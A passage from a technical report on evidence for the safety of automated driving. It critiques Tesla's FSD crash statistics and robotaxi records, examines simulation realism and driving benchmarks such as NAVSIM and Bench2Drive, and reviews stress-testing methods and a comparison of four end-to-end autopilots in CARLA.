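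Reuters (2026) published an investigation of these figures on 28 May. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method, and ten called the result misleading marketing. The largest error was a mismatch in severity. Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compares them with crashes that required a tow truck, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation with airbag crashes on both sides, which reduced Tesla's claimed ratio of miles between crashes from ten to about three. The same correction would reduce the later ratio, 5.3 million miles to 699,000, from 7.6 to about 2.5.

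Tesla says it chose the data on tow-away crashes because those crashes are closest in severity to its own major collisions. This defence is weak because the same federal data identify crashes in which airbags deployed.

Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times as safe, because other differences remain:

- **Newer cars.** The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so many of the other cars lack automatic emergency braking.
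- **Road mix.** Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer.
- **The time limit.** Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on within the last 5 seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30.
- **Driver intervention.** A human supervises every mile and prevents some of the crashes.

The road mix alone can produce a sizeable difference in crash rates. Suppose every driver has 1 crash per million miles on highways and 3 on other roads. An average driver who does a third of their miles on highways has 2.33 crashes per million miles, while a Tesla that does 64% of its miles on highways has 1.72, or 26% fewer, without driving any better. The 64% comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, which reports that non-highway miles rose from 36% of the total in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026.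 Such a shift can also raise Tesla's combined crash rate even if its driving has not changed.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Its best defence is in its published method, where it calls the comparison between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven by hand the most direct. That comparison removes most of the objections about car age and crash severity, since both groups use the same vehicles and automatic reporting.

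The advantage is smaller on that basis. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's figures for North America in 2025, which show reductions in major collisions ranging from 40% on local streets to 69% on larger urban roads, apparently compared with manually driven Teslas. These reductions correspond to 1.7 to 3.2 times as many miles between collisions, well below seven times.

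Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could explain part of even this reduction. They can turn it off when traffic looks difficult, and research cited by Reuters finds that drivers often do so with such systems. Suppose FSD and manual driving are equally safe, and hard stretches of local street are ten times as risky as easy ones. If hard stretches make up 2% of FSD miles and 12% of manual miles, FSD will show 43% fewer crashes per mile. The 5-second limit can also make FSD look safer than it is. If a driver takes control 6 seconds before a crash that FSD set in motion, Tesla leaves the crash out of the FSD total and may count it as a manual-driving crash.

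To settle this, researchers would need to know where and when drivers switch FSD on and off, but Tesla keeps that data secret. They also cannot learn much from individual cases. Hill and Parkinson (2026) had to work from redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The figures are compatible with a real benefit from supervised FSD, but they do not establish how large it is, and they are not evidence that FSD could drive safely alone. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on crossings. Reuters did not see the clips, but if the accounts are right, some miles that included these near-misses are counted as safe FSD miles.

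In a second report on 15 June, Reuters said Tesla had given the same figures to Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). A day later, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they repeat most of the objections and add that Tesla's count may omit some of the worst crashes, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. The senators also want companies to disclose their mileage, road types and methods, which would let outsiders make the comparisons that Teoh and colleagues could make only for Waymo.

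### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis could show how well its system drives without a human driver, but their record is still very small. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin up to mid-January 2026, or about one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for ordinary drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash about four times as often.

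That comparison repeats the mistake in the first row of the IIHS table. The robotaxi count comes from federal crash reports, which include very minor contacts. By the same method, Waymo's 372 reports come to one every 134,000 miles, which would make Waymo look worse than human drivers too. Tesla's rate was still more than twice Waymo's, but its 14 crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Some of the cars also had a human monitor on board, so the record was not fully driverless.

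Tesla later launched the Cybercab, which it built without a steering wheel or pedals. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covers its first two months of service. Only four of the eight crashes happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Both crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a test driver. We can infer almost nothing about the risk of a serious crash from four slow collisions.

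### What a good average can hide

A fleet can have fewer crashes overall and still be worse for some people. At human rates, about 93 of the 1,024 injury crashes expected over Waymo's mileage would have involved pedestrians. If Waymo's cars had injured pedestrians in twice that many crashes, 186, and everything else had stayed the same, its total would have been 362 injury crashes, still 65% below the human figure.

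Waymo publishes enough detail to rule this out for the main groups. Its cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65. Smaller datasets don't have enough crashes for this check. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Even 271 million miles are too few to check narrower groups, such as wheelchair users or children near schools. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica after braking from about 17 mph to 6, causing minor injuries. One such crash is not enough to determine whether the cars are better or worse than human drivers near schools.

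The mix of crash types also changes. Front-to-rear collisions make up 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but 48% of Waymo's, because Waymo has nearly eliminated injury crashes at intersections but reduced front-to-rear ones by only about half. That reduction is much smaller than the average across all crash types.

A new type of failure can be serious without changing the average crash rate much. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. This is one injury crash among many in a crash table, but it was enough to end Cruise's driverless programme, because a human driver would be expected to realise that someone was under the car.

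A long record can also hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. If a new release tripled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have about 35 in the first month instead of 12. Waymo's cumulative injury crash rate would still be 80% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 82% lower before. An operator has to track each release separately to notice the problem, and even then it needs enough crashes to tell whether the increase is due to chance.

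Crash counts leave out some harms. The senators' letter lists driverless cars that block emergency vehicles or stop suddenly in traffic, and cites a report that five Waymo cars obstructed first responders during a shooting. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the patient may die without any crash to count.

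## Simulating the road for a system that drives from raw sensor data

Road miles accumulate slowly, and they are full evidence only for the software version that drove them. In simulation, a developer can test every new release in thousands of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. The results are only as reliable as the simulation is realistic, and an end-to-end system needs a far more detailed simulation than a modular planner does.

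### Why an object list is not enough

Engineers can test a modular planner without images. For the left turn, the simulator supplies an entry such as "oncoming car, 70 m away, 14 m/s", moves the test car as the planner commands, and updates the entry. Describing thirty road users with six numbers each takes 180 numbers per time step. Testing this way leaves out perception errors (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*).

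An end-to-end system takes raw sensor data instead of a list of objects, so the simulator has to produce what every camera would record. Six 1920 × 1080 cameras together record about 12 million pixels per frame. Glare, wet asphalt and reflections all have to look right, because the network may react to any of them. The images must also change with the car's actions. If the car edges forward to see past a parked van, the next frame has to show what is behind the van.

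In a closed-loop test, the system's output affects the sensor data it receives next, while in an open-loop test it does not. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found 29 that tested complete modular systems but only 8 that tested end-to-end ones.

### Replayed logs and game engines

The simplest method is to play back the images from a recorded drive while the system plans a path at each moment. The images are real, but the car cannot leave the recorded path. If the human driver waited at a junction and the system decides to go, the next image still shows the view from the stop line, so the tester learns what the system would have done first but not what would have happened next.

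CARLA, the most common simulator in the review, works like a video game. Engineers supply 3D models of streets and vehicles, set the weather and script the traffic, and the program draws the view from wherever the car goes. The car can drive anywhere in the modelled town, but the images look artificial. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that hand-configured traffic can also differ from real conditions. It recreates 15 real intersections in CARLA and fills them with 800 traffic scenarios taken from 100 hours of video. This makes the traffic more realistic, but the images are still synthetic.

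### Reconstructed and generated scenes

Neural reconstruction fits a 3D model to a recorded drive. In Gaussian splatting, the model consists of a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the pictures it renders match the recorded ones, and it can then render views from places the car never went. The method works best close to the recorded route. Further away, the view would include surfaces that no camera recorded, and Waymo (2026) reports that the images then break down.

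Simulating other road users is also a problem. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, to drive in reconstructed scenes. In its tests in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the test car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may drive into it.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) combines two methods by rendering reconstructed scenes inside CARLA. In a trial on one urban driving scenario, these scenes reproduced an end-to-end model's real-road behavior more closely than ordinary simulation did.

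A generative world model is a network that learns from large amounts of video to predict what the sensors will record next. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the usual formula:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ, c)

Here *o* stands for the sensor observations, *a* for the car's actions, and *c* for optional controls such as the weather. The model generates a frame, the driving system reacts to it, and the reaction becomes an input for the next frame.

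The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera and lidar data. Waymo's engineers can change the car's route, the road layout and the other road users, or describe new weather in words. They have generated a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates matching video for several cameras in British, American and German settings. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve trained it on ten times as much data. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes how GAIA-3 can replay a real drive with a different path for the test car while keeping the rest of the scene consistent.

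A world model can always generate a next frame, but the frame may be wrong. Missing data often causes visible flaws in a reconstruction, whereas a world model fills the gap with something plausible. A tester may not notice, for example, that an empty pavement behind a van was generated without any data about what was there. Waymo acknowledges that quality is also harder to keep stable in longer simulations.

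Generating images also takes a lot of computation. Waymo reduces it by training smaller models to reproduce the output of large ones, and by combining generated sensor data with a compact description of objects and roads. *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the network's internal signals directly instead of generating images. This takes less computation, but the part of the network that processes images never runs on the simulated frames, so the test cannot detect failures in that part, such as errors caused by glare.

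### What open-loop scores miss

Researchers used to compare end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, by measuring how far each planned path was from the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the finding that exposed the weakness of this test: a simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration, with no images, matched the best published results. A planner that copies the car's current motion, the shortcut behind the inertia problem, gets a good average score on such recordings but doesn't react when a child runs into the road.

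Wang and colleagues also compared this path error with closed-loop driving scores for seven planners and found no significant correlation. UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, also uses recorded images but scores the likely consequences of a plan. The system plans the next four seconds, and a simple vehicle model follows the plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes. The original score is:

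PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. The other terms measure time to collision, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that causes a collision with another vehicle scores 0. A safe, comfortable plan that makes half the expected progress scores 9.5 / 12, or 79 out of 100. A later version, EPDMS, also scores compliance with traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

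The main NAVSIM test set has 12,146 scenarios. A harder set of 450, called navhard, also checks whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Its developers rendered images in advance from positions the car might reach, and the planner must plan again from each one. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a position *d* metres from the end of the first plan has a weight proportional to exp(−*d*² / 0.2). If two prepared positions are 0.3 and 0.6 metres away, the nearer gets 79% of the weight. But the weights always add to 1, so a plan that ends 2 metres from every prepared position still gets a score, based on places the car would not have reached. *SV-WAM* (2026) reports that all methods score markedly lower on navhard than on the main set.

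### Closed-loop scores and where they stand

Bench2Drive tests planners in closed loop on 220 short CARLA routes with 44 kinds of interactive situation. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route after hitting a vehicle and running a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42. The success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

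Wang and colleagues compiled published results up to spring 2026, including these:

| Planner | NAVSIM (PDMS) | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |

The highest success rate they list is 71.4% of routes, for a planner called DiffRefiner. On NAVSIM, strong planners still typically score in the low nineties, and *SimVTA* (2026) reported 91.3 in October.

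For the eight planners with complete results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. NAVSIM therefore predicts closed-loop results much better than path error does, although eight planners are a small sample. SafeDrive fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because they say the version of the driving score they used leaves those penalties out. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the score the same way.

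A planner can also earn a high driving score for the wrong decision. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested planners in CARLA on a road that two parked cars had made too narrow for the test car. One planner pushed through, touching the cars, and averaged 52.2, while those that correctly stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Planners that reliably stopped there still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic, which the left turn requires. Bench2Drive's comfort measure had a similar fault. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and time spent standing still, which a corrected measure reduced to 0.06.

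By the zero-failure formula, completing all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 1.4% per route. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive also supplies 2 million CARLA frames for training. A planner trained on those frames learned to drive in CARLA, so its score does not apply to a network that learned from real roads.

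### How to check a simulator

A simulator creates false confidence if the car passes in simulation but would crash on the road, and a false alarm if the car crashes only in simulation. The best way to check for both errors is a paired run, in which the same software handles the same situation in simulation and on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting how often each error occurs, separately for routine cases and for those close to the threshold between passing and failing.

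How real simulated sensor data looks to a person is a poor guide to its accuracy, because a network may react to differences too slight for a person to see and ignore obvious ones. Testers therefore have to compare how the car behaves. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares the same driving policy in a reconstruction-based simulator and in the paper's own generative one, keeping everything else the same. This isolates how the images affect the car's driving, but only real drives could show which simulator is more accurate.

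A simulator also has to reproduce timing and vehicle motion accurately. If simulated images reach the network 0.1 seconds sooner than real ones, a car travelling at 14 m/s has an extra 1.4 metres to stop. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the simulator produced at least 3.5 times the real vehicle's peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of its roll. More sideways acceleration should make a vehicle lean more, so the simulated physics was wrong, but the researchers noticed only when they compared matched runs.

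The simulated behavior of other road users is harder to validate, because a recording contains only one of their possible reactions. If the test car goes where the recorded driver waited, testers cannot tell from the recording whether the oncoming driver would have braked. They can compare general patterns in simulated and real traffic, such as how closely drivers follow and how hard they brake, but the real data comes mostly from ordinary traffic, while the dangerous cases depend on how drivers react in emergencies.

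Few studies trace an error from the sensors to the test result. Of the 235 in the review, only three reported measures of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes together.

Paired runs can also make real tests more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used 138 real drives through intersections, simulated copies of them and 781 further simulated drives. Their method in its simplest form is:

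estimate = real average + β × (average of the further simulated drives − average of the simulated copies)

The factor β depends on how closely simulated and real results agree. In the real drives alone, the closest distance to another vehicle averaged 10.6 metres. The additional simulated drives had closer encounters than the simulated copies of the real drives, which suggests that the real sample was slightly easier than usual. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 9.6 metres. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 real drives. In a test with a walking robot, simulated and real results had a correlation of only 0.07, and the simulator barely helped.

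The intersection result is impressive, but it concerns an average distance, and Luo and colleagues say their method does not cover rare, extreme outcomes such as crashes. The simulator also reconstructed drives made by the same policy, so the simulated car probably stayed near the recorded route, where reconstruction is most accurate.

### How a small simulator error changes the crash rate

Suppose a developer simulates 100,000 hazardous encounters in realistic proportions and the car crashes in 100 of them. If a car meets one such hazard every 1,000 miles, the simulation represents 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock use a figure of 190 reported crashes for human drivers over the same distance, so the simulated car appears to do much better. In both cases below, half of the simulated crashes would not happen on a real road, but the simulator misses different numbers of real crashes.

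| | 0.1% of passes are wrong | 1% of passes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crashes that would also happen on the road | 50 | 50 |
| Simulated passes that would be crashes on the road | 100 | 999 |
| Real crashes per 100 million miles | 150 | 1,049 |
| Runs with the correct result | 99.85% | 98.95% |

In the right-hand column, the simulator is correct almost 99% of the time. Its results imply that the car crashes about half as often as human drivers, but the car actually crashes more than five times as often. Simulated passes outnumber simulated crashes by about a thousand to one, so if even a small share of the passes are wrong, the missed crashes outnumber the ones the simulator found. Running a million encounters would reduce the effect of chance, but the estimate would still be wrong.

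To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of simulated passes are wrong, the developer would need to repeat about 3,000 of them on the road or a test track without a crash. If the developer repeated 138 without a crash, the share of wrong passes could still be as high as 2.1% at the same confidence level, which would allow more than 2,000 additional crashes.

### A learned driver in a learned world

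A simulator that learned from the same data as the driving system may have the same gaps. Waymo writes that its driver, its simulator and the critic that evaluates the driving are "all fueled by the same underlying AI". Suppose this shared model has learned to treat mobility scooters as pedestrians. The driver predicts that a scooter will cross at walking pace, the simulator moves it at that pace, and the critic flags nothing. The car passes the test, although a real scooter might cross twice as fast.

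Training in the simulator can add to the problem. Waymo trains its driving system partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results in simulation. If simulated drivers always brake when the car pulls out, the system may learn to pull out too early, and a test in the same simulator would not expose the habit.

Waymo's strongest argument for its simulator is that Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of video than Waymo's own cars have recorded, which should help it show rare objects the fleet has never encountered. The argument is weaker for lidar, because Waymo had to teach the model to produce lidar data for its own sensors and presumably has no real lidar recording of a tornado to compare with a simulated one. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

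Wayve says early studies show that GAIA-3 tests closely match real driving results, but James gives no figures. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a British government-funded project to validate models like GAIA-3 for safety evaluation. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical use.

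Developers can reduce the circularity by training both the driver and the simulator without some of the real drives and reserving those drives for paired tests. The reserved drives need to include departures from ordinary paths, because a simulator that reproduces recorded routes well may still be inaccurate elsewhere. Testing in a second simulator that was built differently also helps. *Lao Siji* collected its simulated driving data only in AlpaSim but also tested the system in two other simulators, which makes it harder for the system to succeed by exploiting one simulator's faults. But all three simulators reconstruct recorded scenes, so they may share some errors, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not show that they match real driving.

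A simulated failure is easier to check than a simulated pass. Engineers can restage a simulated crash on a test track to see whether the real car also crashes, but they cannot restage 99,900 passes to find the few that are wrong. An imperfect simulator can therefore be useful for finding faults even when its estimate of the crash rate is unreliable.

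## Searching for failures and estimating rare crashes in simulation

Developers use simulation both to find failures and to estimate how often they happen, which require different methods. Engineers looking for failures can make the traffic as hostile as they like, because one convincing crash is enough to start a repair. But to estimate a crash rate, they need situations in realistic proportions or a way to correct for unrealistic proportions. If a directed search produces 500 crashes, engineers can't tell from that number alone how often the car would crash on the road.

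### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to draw situations at random, in the proportions in which they occur in traffic, and count the crashes. If the chance of a crash in one run is *p*, then *n* runs produce about *np* crashes, and chance makes that count vary by about √(*np*). The relative error is therefore:

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(*np*)

Estimating a crash rate with an error of 10% requires about 100 simulated crashes. If a crash happens once in a million runs, the developer needs about 100 million runs. At 10 seconds per run, the simulations would take one computer about 32 years.

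*Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the American robotaxi developer Zoox, calculates what this costs. In its example, a developer checks that a car breaks some safety limit no more than once per 50,000 miles by simulating ten times that distance in each service area. Renting the computers costs about $93,000 for every change to the code. By the same formula, checking for an event that happens once per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of deaths with human drivers, would cost $186 million per change. The example leaves out savings from running simulations faster than real time or several to a machine. But ten times the target distance yields only about 10 events, so the estimate would still have a relative error of about 32%.

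### Falsification

Falsification is a directed search for situations in which the system fails. Random testing treats a run that ends 20 metres from a collision and one that ends 20 centimetres from it as equal passes. Falsification uses the difference. The tester defines a safety margin for each run, for example:

margin = smallest distance to another road user during the run − required distance

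A negative margin is a failure. The search program picks values for the scenario's parameters, runs the simulation, and uses the resulting margin to pick the next values.

In the cut-in from the scenario tests, the Japanese model driver lost about 23 metres of the initial gap before the speeds matched. If the required distance is zero, runs with gaps of 45 and 35 metres would leave margins of 22 and 12 metres. Each metre taken off the gap removes a metre of margin, so the program tries a gap of about 23 metres next and finds where the margin reaches zero within a few runs. With 15 parameters the pattern is harder to find, and many testers use genetic algorithms, which keep the settings with the smallest margins, mix and slightly alter them, and run new tests with the resulting settings.

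A search guided by the safety margin works well when the margin shrinks gradually towards the failure. But an end-to-end network may keep a comfortable distance in every run until one pattern of light completely hides a pedestrian, and the earlier runs then contain no trend that the search could follow to that failure.

Bulat and colleagues distinguish searching for failures from measuring the boundary at which a car's behaviour changes. Engineers who find a single crash at a gap of 20 metres do not know whether the car also crashes at 22. If they know one release starts to fail at 20 metres and the next at 24, they can see the update made the car worse. Locating the boundary requires many repeated runs, which Bulat and colleagues consider too computationally demanding at present in simulators that render realistic images.

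The search program can also control other vehicles. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, using realistic images, both in ordinary traffic and among vehicles that deliberately obstructed the car. Both models scored markedly lower in the obstructive traffic, which suggests that the traffic rather than the image quality caused the drop. But human drivers would also crash more often among vehicles that try to hit them, so the lower scores alone do not show that the models drove badly.

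### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only minimises the margin often ends in absurd situations, such as a pedestrian sprinting sideways into the car. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a system that prevents mid-air collisions. The method needs no knowledge of the system's internal structure, so it suits an end-to-end network.

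Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The search works as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, with a pedestrian near the kerb.
2. A search program, the solver, chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's sensor readings are.
3. The simulator moves everything forward by one time step, including the car's own response.
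4. The simulator reports how unusual the solver's choice was and whether the car has hit the pedestrian.
5. The solver receives a reward, chooses the next action, and continues until a collision or the time limit.
6. The solver repeats the whole run many times and learns which choices earn the highest reward.

Since the solver controls everything random in the simulation, engineers can replay a crash exactly by repeating its choices.

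The reward at each step is:

- 0 for a collision
- −log(1 + *M*) for a step without a collision, where *M* measures how far the action is from what a model of pedestrians expects
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance in metres) if the run ends without a collision

The solver receives no penalty for a step in which everything goes as expected. An action with *M* = 3, roughly three standard deviations from normal, brings a penalty of log 4, or about 1.4. If the car misses the pedestrian by 2 metres, the penalty is 12,000, and if it misses by 5 metres, the penalty is 15,000. The solver therefore learns to bring the pedestrian close to the car, then to cause a collision, and then to cause one with less unusual behaviour.

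Koren and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning identified more probable crashes than a tree search did, and in fewer simulation steps. The car was easy to make crash because it ran a simple rule-based driving model that ignored any pedestrian who was not yet in the road, and both solvers exploited that weakness.

What counts as "most likely" also depends on the pedestrian model, in which people are expected to keep walking at a constant velocity wherever the car is. A pedestrian who sees the car and stops would therefore count as unlikely behavior. Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work. To apply the method to an end-to-end system, testers would also have to alter the images instead of adding errors to measured positions, and model how likely each alteration is.

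Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing also tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and keeps finding the same types. They built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a larger and more varied set of failures.

Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another. This could be particularly useful after retraining, because a developer could search directly for situations where the new release crashes and the old one does not.

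Even a perfect search of this kind would not give the crash rate. Suppose the most likely path to a crash has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other paths are each a tenth as likely. Together, those other paths have a probability of one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times that of the most likely path.

### Whether a failure is realistic and avoidable

Engineers have to decide which of the failures they find are worth fixing. A failure is realistic if the situation could occur on the road and the car would behave the same way there as in the simulator. Testers can compare the speeds and accelerations of the other simulated road users with traffic data, and restage the crash on a test track to rule out a simulator fault.

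Testers can decide whether a realistic crash was avoidable by calculating from the car's braking and acceleration whether any safe manoeuvre existed, or by comparing the car with a model of a human driver, as JAMA and Waymo do. Li and colleagues object that comparisons with human drivers aim to show that the car does better overall, so they may overlook cases where the car fails and a human would succeed. Waymo's group totals have this weakness, which JAMA avoids by applying its limit to each case.

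The calculation also leaves out anything the car could have done before the test began. If the test starts with the car already rounding a blind corner too fast and a child in the road, there may be no manoeuvre that avoids the crash, although slowing down earlier would have prevented it. Testers should therefore rerun the test from several seconds earlier before they call a crash unavoidable. Truly unavoidable crashes are still useful for checking whether the car reduces the harm.

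### How four end-to-end autopilots were tested

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) used tests designed so that a safe manoeuvre always existed. It tested four open research systems in CARLA: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. MILE outputs steering and speed commands directly, while the other three output a path for a conventional controller to follow. InterFuser also has a safety module that adjusts the speed of the planned path, and LMDrive contains a large language model.

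The layout is the same as in the researchers' experiments on hard and easy cases, with one approaching car and one stationary car further on. The test car can wait or go. Waiting is safe if it can stop before the zone where its route meets the approaching car's. Going through a crossing is safe if both of these conditions hold:

- approaching car's speed × time to clear the zone ≤ approaching car's distance
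- braking distance at the exit speed ≤ distance to the stationary car

When the routes merge, the approaching car also needs room to brake behind the test car. End-to-end systems have no written acceleration rule that could be used to calculate these values, so the researchers measured them. For example, they placed an obstacle at increasing distances until the car could stop in time.

InterFuser needs about 4.8 seconds to clear a 20-metre crossing from rest. A car approaching at 5 m/s covers 24 metres in that time, so InterFuser can safely go if the other car is at least 24 metres away and at least 2.3 metres of road are free after the crossing. The researchers then varied both distances around these limits. Every moving car ran the autopilot under test, so no other driving software could have caused a collision. They ran each test five times because CARLA can produce slightly different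 sensor data for the same situation.

The results varied even between identical tests. In repeated runs of one merge, with the approaching car 11.3 metres away, InterFuser waited safely once, merged safely twice, hit the other car once, and was hit by it once.

MILE behaved consistently but failed within a narrow range of distances. When merging from rest, it always waited if the approaching car was 7.5 metres away or closer, and always merged safely at 12.5 metres or more. At 10 metres, it crashed in all five runs for every position of the stationary car except right at the merge point. A tester who tried only 5, 15 and 20 metres would have found no crash.

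The researchers compared these results with their earlier tests of four modular autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators.

| Manoeuvre | End-to-end systems | Modular systems |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | All could wait or merge safely, but crashed near the limit; Transfuser and LMDrive sometimes left the road | All could wait or merge safely; none left the road |
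| Changing lane | Three never changed lane, even with ample room | Only Autoware was this cautious |
| Crossing at a yield sign | None waited safely in any test | Three sometimes waited safely, though violations were common |
| Crossing at traffic lights | None showed both safe stopping and safe crossing | Three showed both |

LMDrive had the strangest failures. At yield signs it often turned right when its route went straight on, and sometimes drove onto the pavement.

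Li and colleagues conclude that end-to-end and modular systems have comparable overall failure rates and are indistinguishable in critical situations. But in their detailed results, the end-to-end systems showed every type of hazard found in the modular ones, as well as route changes and departures from the road.

Neither conclusion is strong evidence about the two designs in general. All eight systems are open, and the end-to-end ones never exceeded 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), which may have hidden faults that appear at higher speeds. The inputs probably differed as well. Li and colleagues describe the simulator in the earlier study as giving each autopilot an already interpreted view of its surroundings, whereas the end-to-end systems had to work from simulated camera or lidar data. The modular systems may therefore have avoided perception errors that the end-to-end systems could make.

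The avoidability rule also makes the test easier for slow cars. At the traffic-light crossing, a faster car has to decide whether to cross on yellow or wait. Transfuser, with a top speed of 4 m/s, could not clear the crossing in time, so waiting was its only safe choice and it passed by always waiting.

### Disagreement with the CARLA Leaderboard

The same researchers ran the four systems on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public test environment in which a car drives long routes through traffic. The score combines route completion with a penalty factor in the same way as Bench2Drive's. These are the results on Longest6, one of the four sets of routes they used:

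| System | Score | Route completed | Penalty factor (1 is best) | Collisions it caused in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 55.8 | 80% | 0.70 | 7 |
| Transfuser | 51.2 | 90% | 0.57 | 20 |
| LMDrive | 19.5 | 24% | 0.81 | 3 |
| MILE | 19.3 | 91% | 0.21 | 6 |

Transfuser came second although it caused far more collisions in ordinary traffic than any other system. LMDrive had the best penalty factor largely because it completed only a quarter of the route, which left it fewer chances to make mistakes.

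InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no merging collisions on the Leaderboard, but all four systems had them in the critical tests. Leaderboard traffic starts from random positions, so two cars rarely reach a merge point at the distances where the decision is difficult. The test car also loses points for a collision regardless of who caused it. Other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 collisions in ordinary traffic across all four sets of routes.

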